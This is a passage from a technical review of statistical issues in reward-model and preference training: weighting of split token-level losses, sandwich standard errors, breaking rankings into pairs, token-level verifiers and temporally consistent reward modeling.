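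*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) gives the general condition for correct coverage. As data accumulate, a composite posterior concentrates on the true parameter if its terms are correctly specified. But the posterior covariance is H⁻¹/n, while the covariance of the estimate across datasets is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. Under typical conditions, a 95% credible region therefore covers the truth 95% of the time only if H equals J. Otherwise the posterior needs a transformation like the curvature adjustment.

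### Answers of unequal length

When answers differ in length, the analyst has to choose a weight for each label as well as for the whole dataset. The earlier finding that the best weights for grouped data vary with the dependence within groups comes from Joe and Lee's *On weighting of bivariate margins in pairwise likelihood*. For a group of n observations, Varin and colleagues give these weights for each pair:

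- 1/(n − 1) when the observations are nearly independent,
- 1/[n(n − 1)] when they are very strongly dependent, and
- 1/[(n − 1)(1 + 0.5(n − 1))] as a compromise that works well in many cases.

A group has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its total weight is n/2 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second. Its total weight under the compromise is n/(n + 1), which is almost constant for large groups, so the compromise comes close to weighting every label equally.

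The same reasoning applies to a split loss, which usually has one term per token comparison rather than one per pair of comparisons. If a label's T terms have scores with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the most precise estimate of a shared margin gives each term a weight of 1/(1 + (T − 1)ρ), so the label's total weight is its effective sample size. The table applies this to the earlier dataset, in which half the pairs have 50 comparisons and a 60% preference for A, and the other half have 350 comparisons and an 80% preference for A.

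| Correlation assumed | Weight of a long pair relative to a short one | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 77.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 70.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% |

Only the last row matches the 70% of labels that favour A. Copied labels belong in that row, so 1/T is the right weight on each term. This weighting also recovers the precision lost to unequal copying, which had left 1,000 labels with the precision of only 640.

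Joe and Lee found that the best weights also depend on which parameter is being estimated. Weighting helps with the mean, but unweighted products of likelihood terms can be better for estimating how strongly observations within a group are related. A preference model has little need to estimate that relationship, because the dependence between copies of a label is known in advance.

Like averaging, weighting leaves the excess in a sum of separate token margins unchanged.

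### One logistic function, or a temperature

The direct way to correct the total margin is to return to a single-term loss, as in DPO. TBPO's own token-level model leads to this loss once it accounts for the shared label, so the choice is not arbitrary. The single-term likelihood counts each label once, so the standard error and the balance with a prior are also correct, as long as different labels are independent.

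A developer who already has a split-trained model can continue training it with the single-term loss. At a total margin of 8.47 and a 70% preference, the average gradient of this loss is 0.30 and pulls the margin down. At the start of ordinary DPO training, the average gradient is 0.20 and pushes the margin up. However, after the switch the model is no longer trained to predict the label from every prefix, which was the reason for splitting.

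If retraining is too expensive, temperature fitting can correct the predictions instead:

1. Collect human labels on pairs that the model did not train on.
2. Compute the model's total margin M for each pair, as the reward of the first response minus that of the second, with the order chosen at random.
3. Find the one positive number τ for which the probabilities σ(M/τ) give the new labels the lowest log loss.
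4. Use σ(M/τ) as the predicted preference from then on.

If every pair has ten terms, a 70% preference and a total margin of 8.47, the best τ is 10. With 1,000 held-out labels, the 95% interval for the corrected prediction runs from about 67% to 73%, so this step does not need a large dataset. A single τ never changes which response the model ranks higher, so accuracy stays the same.

Recalibration is harder when pairs differ in length. Suppose half the pairs have ten terms and a total margin of 8.47, the other half have 100 terms and a total margin of 84.7, and 70% of people prefer A in each pair. The best single temperature τ is about 91, which gives a predicted preference for A of 52% in the short pairs and 72% in the long ones. The long pairs dominate the fit because a change in 1/τ shifts their scaled margins ten times as much.

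Dividing each total by its own number of terms would fix this example, but not every one. For the ten prefixes whose win probability rose from 50% to 70%, the total was 4.13. Dividing it by ten predicts 60%, while dividing it by 4.9 gives the correct 70%. It is safer to fit a separate temperature for each range of lengths, or to let τ vary smoothly with length, and then to check calibration within each range.

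Dividing the implicit reward by a temperature τ also doesn't change how the language model writes. The reward is β times a log-ratio, so the division only replaces β with β/τ in the reward formula and leaves the model's text probabilities unchanged. Temperature scaling therefore improves predictions only when the model is used to score answers, not to write them.

### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman made the main objection to sandwich corrections in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). He argued that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may repair the variance, but it "ignores bias, which may be appreciable", and the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics.

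A sandwich correction can help with copied labels, because the naive standard error can be far too small even when the estimate of the shared margin is correct. It does not repair a sum of token margins, where it puts an accurate interval around the wrong total.

One reply is to change what the parameter means. Buja and co-authors define a regression slope as the slope of the best straight-line approximation in the population, whether or not the true relationship is linear. A sandwich or bootstrap standard error is then the right error for a well-defined quantity, though they accept that this quantity depends on which cases happen to be in the population. This change may help little. In a simulated example on Stata's blog, the robust intervals from a misspecified probit model covered the value to which the estimate converges, but that value was a poor guide to the effects the analyst wanted.

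The sandwich can also be used to detect misspecification. King and Roberts (2014) argue that misspecification often leaves signs in the data and biases at least some estimated quantity, so an analyst who finds a large gap between the ordinary and robust standard errors should fix the model. A split loss would fail this check every time, because copying the label makes H and J differ even when each term is right. Comparing σ(total margin) with held-out labels is a better test of whether the preference strength is wrong.

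In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), Andrew Gelman says he would rather model the clustering directly, though he grants that robust standard errors help researchers who don't want to. Direct modeling takes a lot of computation for most composite likelihoods, but here the joint model is one logistic function of a sum and takes less computation than the product it replaces. This makes it unusually hard to defend keeping the product and correcting its standard errors against Freedman's objection.

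### Robust errors on leaderboards

Sandwich corrections are an established tool for ranking language models from preference data. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people vote between answers from two models, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. On 213,576 votes, the sandwich and bootstrap intervals often looked the same.

The way that ranking defines its target is a version of Buja's reply. The paper defines the scores through a nonparametric extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which is still meaningful when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. If the ordinary model is correct, the scores equal its usual coefficients.

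Each vote contributes one logistic term, so the sandwich here guards against a wrong preference model, not against split labels. It would account for one person casting many related votes only if the analyst grouped the votes by person. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, groups its scores by pair before computing the sandwich. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses 100 bootstrap resamples. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cautions that Bradley-Terry intervals are valid only if the model's conditions hold, and examines how violations affect the Arena's rankings.

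### Obstacles in large networks

A leaderboard has one parameter per model and far more votes than models. A language model has far more parameters than preference labels, and the sandwich formula then fails for several reasons.

The theorem behind the sandwich correction, as stated in Breheny (2025), *Likelihood theory*, requires a unique best-fitting parameter and an invertible curvature matrix H. In a large network, many parameter settings make the same predictions, so some directions have no curvature and H⁻¹ does not exist. Reid (2024) lists too many parameters and irregular parameter spaces among the conditions under which standard likelihood theory fails.

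J is no easier to estimate. Each label contributes one summed score, so 100,000 labels give information about at most 100,000 of the billions of directions in parameter space. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the full matrix would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. If the network fits its training labels closely, the scores shrink towards zero, and so does the estimate of J, even if people disagree a lot.

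Early stopping violates another assumption behind the sandwich formula, that the scores of all the labels sum to zero at the estimate. The formula then describes the variability of the point where they do sum to zero, which training never reached.

One compromise is to freeze the network and study only its last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a separate reward model in which the reward can be a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the prompt and response. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. A model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so J has about 17 million entries, which a computer can handle. A few tens of thousands of labels may be enough to estimate it. The resulting standard errors leave out uncertainty in the features. An implicit reward has no final layer of reward weights, so applying the method to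 DPO would require a linear approximation around the trained model.

A developer can avoid the sandwich matrices by resampling whole labels, repeating the training with the same stopping rule, and measuring how much the margins vary. Doing this 100 times takes little computation for a leaderboard, but for a language model it means 100 training runs. The resampled margins also centre on whatever the training procedure tends to produce, whether or not that is correct, so Freedman's objection still applies.

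Held-out labels test a reward model's predictions directly, without requiring H or J. *RewardUQ* scores a reward model's predicted probabilities and its uncertainty bounds separately. A split-trained model would need both checks, because temperature scaling could correct the probabilities and leave the bounds as narrow as before.

The table shows how far each correction reaches when a split loss copies one label to all its terms.

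| Correction | Standard errors too small | Too much weight against a prior or penalty | Total margin grows with the number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich or bootstrap grouped by label | Repairs | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying the log-likelihood by H/J | Repairs if the terms share one parameter | Repairs if the terms share one parameter | No effect |
| Curvature adjustment | Repairs if H and J have inverses and the peak is finite | Repairs under the same conditions | No effect |
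| Weight of 1/T on each term | As for H/J, and removes the extra influence of long answers | As for H/J | No effect |
| Temperature fitted on held-out labels | No effect | Corrects the average strength of predictions, not the fit | Repairs if τ can vary with length; the text probabilities stay the same |
| One logistic function of the summed scores | Repairs if labels are independent | Repairs | Removes the cause |

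## Experiments and theory on rankings broken into pairs

Copying one label to many tokens is fairly new, but developers of reward models faced a similar problem earlier. To collect comparisons faster, they ask one person to rank K answers to a prompt, convert the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine), and train on every pair. Statisticians call this conversion rank-breaking.

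Some of these pairs follow from the others. If a person ranks three answers A, B, C, then A over B and B over C together imply A over C. By the chain rule, this third pair should contribute a factor of 1 to the likelihood, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a logistic term like the others. In a ranking of K answers, the K − 1 pairs of neighbours determine the rest, so 3 of the 6 pairs are deducible with four answers and 28 of the 36 with nine.

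### InstructGPT's batches

The best-known report of overfitting on pairs taken from rankings is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one element of a batch and averaged the pair losses, so that each of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers had a weight of 1/36. This stopped the overfitting and improved both accuracy and log loss on validation data. The description of the experiment gives no figures for either improvement. The gain in log loss is more relevant here because accuracy does not detect overconfidence.

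According to a footnote, shuffling the pairs causes overfitting because it repeats answers. Each answer can be used in K − 1 separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine, and the model already tended to overfit after one pass through the data. When the pairs are grouped, the network processes each answer once per pass, which also saves computation.

*HRLAIF* (2024), which trains on AI feedback, reports the same overfitting with shuffled pairs and the same remedy. Lambert describes grouping and averaging as typical practice, and adds that without averaging, prompts with more answers would contribute more to the loss.

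In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) use a variant of this rule for a Chinese reward model with about five answers per prompt. Their program puts all of a prompt's answers into one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches. No answer appears in two batches, so pairs split between batches never enter the loss. They give overfitting as one reason for the rule and computation as the more important one. Their ablation study concerns the dataset, not the batching.

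They also add the average squared reward to the loss, which limits overconfidence more directly. For an isolated pair whose label always favours the same answer, the loss as printed is minimised at a margin of 0.67, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 66%.

### The scientists' ratings

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses, based on the scientists' own papers, for qualities that included novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They turned the ratings into pairs and trained a reward model on them. Five hypotheses give ten pairs, some of which follow from others. When the training data included those pairs, accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on the test data, so Bao and colleagues kept only the four consecutive pairs, from (h₁, h₂) to (h₄,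 h₅).

The paper mentions this in the methods and the supplement but doesn't report a full ablation. The supplement compares five base models, several ways of combining the three qualities, training by scientific field and a grid of hyperparameters, but it has no table comparing ways to choose pairs.

The gap is also hard to interpret. With consecutive pairs only, the chosen base model reached a test accuracy of about 61%, so leaving out the other pairs apparently did little to improve its predictions of new preferences. Training accuracy changed more, falling close to test accuracy. One explanation is that the model memorised less. Another is that hypotheses far apart in a ranking are easier to tell apart than neighbours, so leaving out the distant pairs made the training data harder. The test set also leaves them out, so a model trained on all ten pairs may have faced harder pairs in testing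 than in training.

Some of the excluded pairs may not have been deducible. The loss gives each pair a label for each of the three qualities, and a single ordering of the hypotheses cannot match all three rankings if they differ. If h₂ is more novel than both h₁ and h₃, those two comparisons don't determine which of h₁ and h₃ is more novel.

### Experiments in which more pairs helped

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in role-play dialogue. Annotators ranked five candidate responses, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each of three selections of pairs, with identical hyperparameters. The first selection contained the four pairs of responses adjacent in the ranking, the second contained the seven pairs that included the best or worst response, and the third contained all ten pairs.

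Training only on pairs of neighbouring responses in the ranking did not converge reliably, and both larger selections of pairs did better. With all ten pairs, performance rose for two passes and declined slightly in the third. When the researchers removed uncertain labels, performance did not decline during training. They attribute the poor convergence with neighbouring pairs to a weak training signal, since neighbouring responses differ little in quality.

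*T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian-language model, also favours training on deducible pairs. It derives extra pairs by transitivity from tournaments between answers. Removing them from the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered all six reported scores, by 0.016 to 0.129.

The different test pairs may explain part of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues tested on consecutive pairs, whereas the role-play benchmark keeps a pair only if one response is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. A model that has learned large differences should do well on the benchmark. More pairs also mean more training steps if the number of passes over the data stays the same. All these comparisons measure how often a model picks the right answer, so they don't show whether its preferences have the right strength.

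### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It assumes that the person picks the best answer with probability proportional to its strength, e^r, then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths of 49, 21 and 9, then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 84.5% of the time. The ranking A, B, C has probability 49/79 × 21/30 = 0.434, but multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.414.

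Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare these two likelihoods for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that both recover the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but that the full ranking likelihood gives more precise estimates in large samples. The variance of the pair estimator has the sandwich form. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

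The size of the difference is easy to derive when all K answers have the same reward. In the pair likelihood, an answer's score is the number of answers it beats minus the (K − 1)/2 expected by chance. For differences between rewards, the variance of random ranks gives H = K/4 and J = K(K + 1)/12, so J/H = (K + 1)/3. The effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by this ratio. For the full ranking likelihood, the information (K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K)/(K − 1) replaces H²/J.

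| Answers ranked | Pairs | Independent comparisons' worth, pair likelihood | Independent comparisons' worth, full likelihood | True standard error ÷ naive one, pair likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.60 | 3.83 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.43 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.80 | 12.34 | 1.83 |

Breaking a ranking into pairs loses only 6% of the information with four answers and 12% with nine. False precision is the larger problem, because a nominal 95% interval from nine-answer rankings would cover the true value about 72% of the time.

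Shuffling the pairs gives a ranking of nine answers six times the weight of a ranking of four, although the longer ranking carries only three times as much information. InstructGPT's averaging overcorrects this by giving every ranking the weight of one comparison, even though a ranking of nine answers is worth about eleven comparisons. As with other grouped data, the best weight lies between these extremes.

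Some methods use the full likelihood of a ranking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons instead of answers. Within a group of similar comparisons, the ones the person decided fastest come first, because quick decisions often indicate strong preferences. A Plackett-Luce model then fits the reward differences to this order. Computing the likelihood requires the whole ranking, so each ranking has to fit into one batch, and the program splits any that are too long.

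In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, the method used 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A control with shuffled response times showed that the gain came from the times themselves. The extra likelihood terms helped because each comparison included a second measurement, the response time.

### Which pairs can be left out

Leaving out deducible pairs to avoid double counting can bias the learned preferences. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) works out which selections of pairs give consistent estimates. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a selection that compares the answer at some position with any lower-ranked answer must compare it with all lower-ranked answers, with equal weight. Different positions may have different weights, including zero. The weights that the analyst gives to particular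 pairs of answers must also be the same whichever answer wins, and must connect all the answers.

Using all pairs meets these conditions, but using only neighbouring pairs fails with three or more answers, because it omits the comparison between the top and bottom answers.

The direction of the resulting error follows from the model. Suppose A and B, with strengths a and b, are neighbours in a ranking, and the answers below them have a total strength of S. The odds that A is the higher of the two are then (a + S)/(b + S), which is closer to even than the correct a/b unless nothing ranks below them. Neighbours-only training therefore learns preferences that are too weak. With the strengths of 49, 21 and 9, it converges to these predictions:

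| Comparison | Correct preference | Learned from neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| B over C | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| A over C | 84.5% | 79.1% |

Comparing only the best and worst answers with the rest instead exaggerates the preference once there are at least four answers, because it leaves out pairs from the middle of the ranking, whose odds are closer to even than they should be. The rule in *CHEEMS* is safer because it skips pairs for lack of room in a batch, not because of their ranks, and each batch still uses all the pairs among the answers it contains.

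These results depend on the assumed model of how people rank answers. Zhao and Xia prove that when the random variation in each answer's appeal follows a normal distribution, only the selection that uses all pairs with equal weights is consistent. The scientists' ratings may not follow either model, and Bao and colleagues' loss also adds a margin that can grow with the gap between ratings, so the percentages in the table are not a forecast for their reward model.

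### Repeated text and repeated evidence

When developers shuffle pairs from rankings, the network processes the same text repeatedly and the loss counts some of the same evidence more than once. Either can happen without the other. If 36 different people judged the 36 pairs among nine answers, no judgment would count twice, but each answer would still appear in eight pairs. The 36 loss terms are still dependent when one person ranks the answers and the whole ranking is processed in a single batch, even though the network then processes each answer only once per pass.

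If all rankings have the same length and the loss has no penalty, averaging does not move the minimum, so grouping can help only by changing how training reaches it. Grouping greatly reduces the number of updates. With 64 elements in a batch, one pass through 64 rankings of nine answers takes 36 updates if each element is a pair, but only one if each element is a whole ranking.

More updates are risky because a single ranking, like an uncontradicted label, may leave the margins without a finite best value. Zhao and Xia show that the fitted rewards stay finite only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. A single ranking fails this condition because no answer beats the top one. Early stopping also provides less restraint when a pass makes 36 times as many updates. Counting the same evidence repeatedly can therefore contribute indirectly to overfitting.

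The evidence on repeated passes is mixed. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of reward models' bias towards long answers, trained reward models for five passes to examine training dynamics. It found no significant fall in held-out accuracy, but stable accuracy does not rule out overconfidence. The reward models it later used were usually trained for one or two passes.

The experiments with shuffled or deducible pairs cannot separate the two factors, because they changed both together. A hypothesis in the scientists' data appears four times per pass with all ten pairs, but only 1.6 times on average with the four consecutive pairs. A cleaner test would collect a fresh judgment for every pair, then compare shuffled with grouped training at an equal number of updates.

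### From pairs to tokens

Rankings understate how far off the naive standard error is when one label is split across tokens, because a ranking contains several judgments rather than one. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.8 for the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers, but by a factor of 6 for 36 copies of one label that share a margin.

A split loss does not need the repetition that InstructGPT's researchers blamed for overfitting, because a language model can compute all the token scores of a response in one pass and the loss can use them all in one update. If repeated processing did cause the overfitting in InstructGPT, that result is not evidence that split losses overfit.

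Breaking a ranking into pairs also does not cause the growth in the total margin. The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C, because all three come from the same rewards. The pair of A and C, though deducible from the other two, has its own term in the loss, which compares this sum with the recorded preference and lowers it if it is too large. A loss that consists only of token terms has no such term for the total.

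When Zhu and colleagues extend their theory to sequences of actions, they model a comparison of two whole sequences with one logistic function of the summed rewards from all the steps. They use a logistic function of Q-values at a single step only when a person has compared two actions at that step. TBPO-Q uses the step-by-step form, but its labels compare whole responses.

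## Experiments that repeat one outcome label at every token

Repeating a label at every token can also improve a model. The best evidence comes from verifiers, which estimate whether a solution to a problem is correct, and from classifiers that sort texts by topic or sentiment. Developers train these models to predict a text's single outcome label after every token. This resembles token-level preference training, except that the developers don't add the predictions together.

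### Verifiers that judge every token

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the program returned the highest-scoring one.

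One version of the verifier made a prediction only after the last token, and another made one after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher solve rate. It was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier was already overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

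Regularisation may explain much of the token-level verifier's advantage. With dropout, which randomly blanks out 20% of the network's internal signals during training, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. Dropout helped the token-level verifier only slightly. Repeating the label seems to have reduced overfitting here. Shuffling ranked pairs in InstructGPT did not, but it also made the network process the same text repeatedly.

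Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the same idea to 2.5 million solutions. They argue that the rest of a solution, from any token onwards, is a sample of how the model might continue, so it "can be viewed as another data-point". This is true of each position separately, but all the continuations within one 5,000-token solution end in the same answer, so together they supply only one outcome. The researchers get new evidence by cutting each of 14 solutions to a problem at four random points and generating a fresh completion from each point, which gives 56 separately checked answers.

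Search guided by the 1.5-billion-parameter token-level predictor solved 45.7% of the problems in four mathematics competitions, compared with 42.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same dataset. The difference is about four problems out of 120. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the label, because the first model predicts outcomes while the Bradley-Terry model compares pairs. More recently, *KARL* (2026) used a similar token-level predictor to guide a search agent.

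### Why these predictions can stay calibrated

Suppose half of all solutions that begin with a certain sentence are correct, and 80% of those that continue with a certain second sentence are correct. A verifier makes a separate prediction for each prefix. Its average log loss is lowest when it predicts 50% after the first sentence and 80% after the second, even though each solution has the same label at both points. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each prediction therefore matches the frequency of correct solutions given the text so far. The same predictions minimize squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used.

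A verifier's output at each token is a complete estimate of the outcome, so if it predicts 70% after each of ten tokens, its final prediction is 70%. In TBPO, adding ten token margins that each correspond to 70% can produce a prediction of 99.98%.

Weakening the repeated label can make the predictions worse. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses a target that moves linearly from 0.5 at the start of a solution to 0 or 1 at the end. Halfway through, the target is 0.75 for a correct solution and 0.25 for an incorrect one. If 80% of the solutions that share a halfway prefix are correct, the average target is 0.65, so the best-fitting prediction is 65%. Repeating the full label at every token would give the correct 80%.

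These are derived results about the best-fitting predictions. The number of solutions, not the number of tokens, still limits the effective sample size.

### Replacing the label with the next prediction

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, compare the repeated label with an alternative. For a text of T tokens with label y, the repeated-label loss is

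−Σ_t log p(y | first t tokens).

In their experiments they divide this sum by T, so that long and short texts count equally.

The proposed alternative starts from the condition that each prediction must equal the average prediction one token later, which a split preference loss does not enforce. If the next word of a film review is equally likely to bring the probability of a positive review to 90% or to 50%, the current prediction should be 70%.

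The temporal-consistency loss trains only the last prediction on the label. Every earlier prediction has the model's own prediction at the next token as its target. A parameter λ mixes the two approaches. The target at the last token is the label, and going backwards from there,

target at t = λ × (target at t + 1) + (1 − λ) × (prediction at t + 1).

For a three-token text whose label is positive, the targets might be:

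| Token | Current prediction | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting λ = 1 repeats the label at every token, and λ = 0 uses it once. For values in between, the label's direct weight is multiplied by λ for each token before the end, so with λ = 0.95 the weights add up to at most 20, however long the text is. The outcome still affects earlier predictions indirectly, through the later predictions that serve as their targets.

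#### A chain in which the repeated label wastes data

To show how much the alternative can help, Maystre and colleagues analyse a chain with several layers of W states each. A sequence visits one random state in each layer, in order. A fair coin toss at the end decides its label, so the correct prediction is 50% in every state.

The repeated-label estimate for a starting state is the fraction of positive labels among the sequences that began there. With W = 10 and 200 sequences, about 20 begin in each state, so the typical error is 0.11. The consistent estimate also uses sequences that began elsewhere, because they pass through the same later states. It therefore uses all 200 in effect, which reduces the typical error to about 0.035. As the number of sequences grows, the squared error of the repeated-label estimate approaches W times that of the consistent one. The repeated-label estimate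 is still right on average, so its extra error comes from unused data rather than overconfidence.

The gain disappears if the sequences share no states. Maystre and colleagues adapted the chain from *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023), which gives the example of a shop that tests 100 web pages, all leading to the same checkout page. Customers from every page help to estimate how often people at the checkout buy. But if the record of the checkout includes the page each customer came from, the checkout becomes 100 separate states and both methods give the same answer.

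Text is like the second case because a prefix contains all its earlier tokens, so two different prefixes never lead to the same longer prefix. If each prefix is a separate state, the factor of W becomes 1. Any gain in a language model must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike, and Maystre and colleagues accept that their theoretical results "no longer strictly apply" in that setting.

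#### Results on texts and arithmetic

They tested the losses by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter language model on medical abstracts (Ohsumed), newsgroup posts, film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG-News). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Text read | Label at last token only | Label at every token | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohsumed | 16 tokens | 45.0 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
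| Ohsumed | All | 80.6 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 16 tokens | 9.4 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| Newsgroups | All | 87.9 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | 16 tokens | 68.4 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| IMDB | All | 94.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| AG-News | 16 tokens | 78.3 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| AG-News | All | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

The gains at 16 tokens are large partly because the last-token model never trained on short openings. A model trained only on 16-token openings is a fairer comparison. The model trained with repeated labels scored 0.8 to 5.7 points higher than that model on three datasets and 7.2 points lower on Newsgroups.

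Maystre and colleagues write that both of their prefix-trained models outperform last-token training on complete texts. Their figures support this claim for the repeated label on only two of the four datasets, with a gain of at most 1.1 points. Temporal consistency did better than the repeated label in seven of the eight rows. On Ohsumed, the repeated label needed a model about ten times as large to match temporal consistency.

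They also report log loss, which was lower with temporal consistency on nearly all datasets and prefix lengths. Log loss penalises both overconfidence and failure to separate the classes, so the improvement could come from either or both. They did not measure calibration error.

The GSM8K verifiers were trained on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. After eight tokens, the temporally consistent verifier gave a random correct solution a higher score than a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time. A program can therefore save computation by starting twice as many solutions as it needs, writing ten tokens of each, and finishing only the half that the verifier scores higher. This method needed 23% to 33% fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

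*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration for models that score partial solutions either. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions is enough to distort the probabilities. If a language model solves only 20% of the problems it attempts, a verifier calibrated on such balanced data would predict a 50% chance of success when the correct figure is 20%.

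The last prediction is also easier for mathematical solutions than for preferences, because a complete solution practically determines whether its answer is correct, whereas people can still disagree after reading two complete responses. The verifier experiments therefore don't test whether a model trained on repeated labels would predict 70% when 70% of people prefer one response.

### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

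Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies the idea to pairwise preferences. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise, and comparing two responses by their scores at the halfway point often identifies the preferred one no better than chance.

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps a single Bradley-Terry term for each pair and adds two penalties for each response:

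- The lookahead penalty is the sum of squared differences between each earlier score and the final score, with a weight of 0.01.
- The smoothness penalty is the sum of squared differences between each score and the next one, with a weight of 0.1.

Training treats the later score in each difference as a fixed target, so the penalties pull earlier scores towards later ones but not the reverse. If every score could vary separately, the final margin would be the same as with the single-term loss. TCRM uses the preference label once and repeats the model's own final score at every token.

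In a real network, the scores share parameters, so strong penalties can damage the final score. With the lookahead penalty alone, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 reduced the final accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 92.7% to 72.8%.

Nikulkov trained models on 90% of a public dataset of about 80,000 response pairs and tested them on the rest. Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher, first when given complete responses and then when given only the first half of each. ImplicitPRM is a DPO-style model, and TC-λ is an adaptation of Maystre and colleagues' method.

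| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
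| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | Not reported | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

In the largest model, TCRM raises halfway accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% and leaves final accuracy almost unchanged. But the first half is more informative in some datasets than in others. When Nikulkov trained and tested TCRM on other datasets, halfway accuracy was 76.1% on UltraFeedback and 66.1% on Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of conversations with an assistant.

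None of these models has a Bradley-Terry term at every token. Even the TC-λ version here adds a squared penalty to an ordinary single-term loss. The experiment shows that developers can get useful scores for partial responses without splitting the label, but it doesn't measure the effect of splitting it.

#### The comparison with implicit rewards

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImplicitPRM, which, like TreeBoN, scores a partial response by summing its DPO token scores. The version in the table applies one logistic function to the difference between the scores of two complete responses, so it too counts each label once. It has the best halfway accuracy in three of the smaller models, but its final accuracy is 6 to 11 points below that of the ordinary reward model. Nikulkov trained it with different software and a learning rate 20 times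 lower, so the form of the reward may not explain the whole gap.

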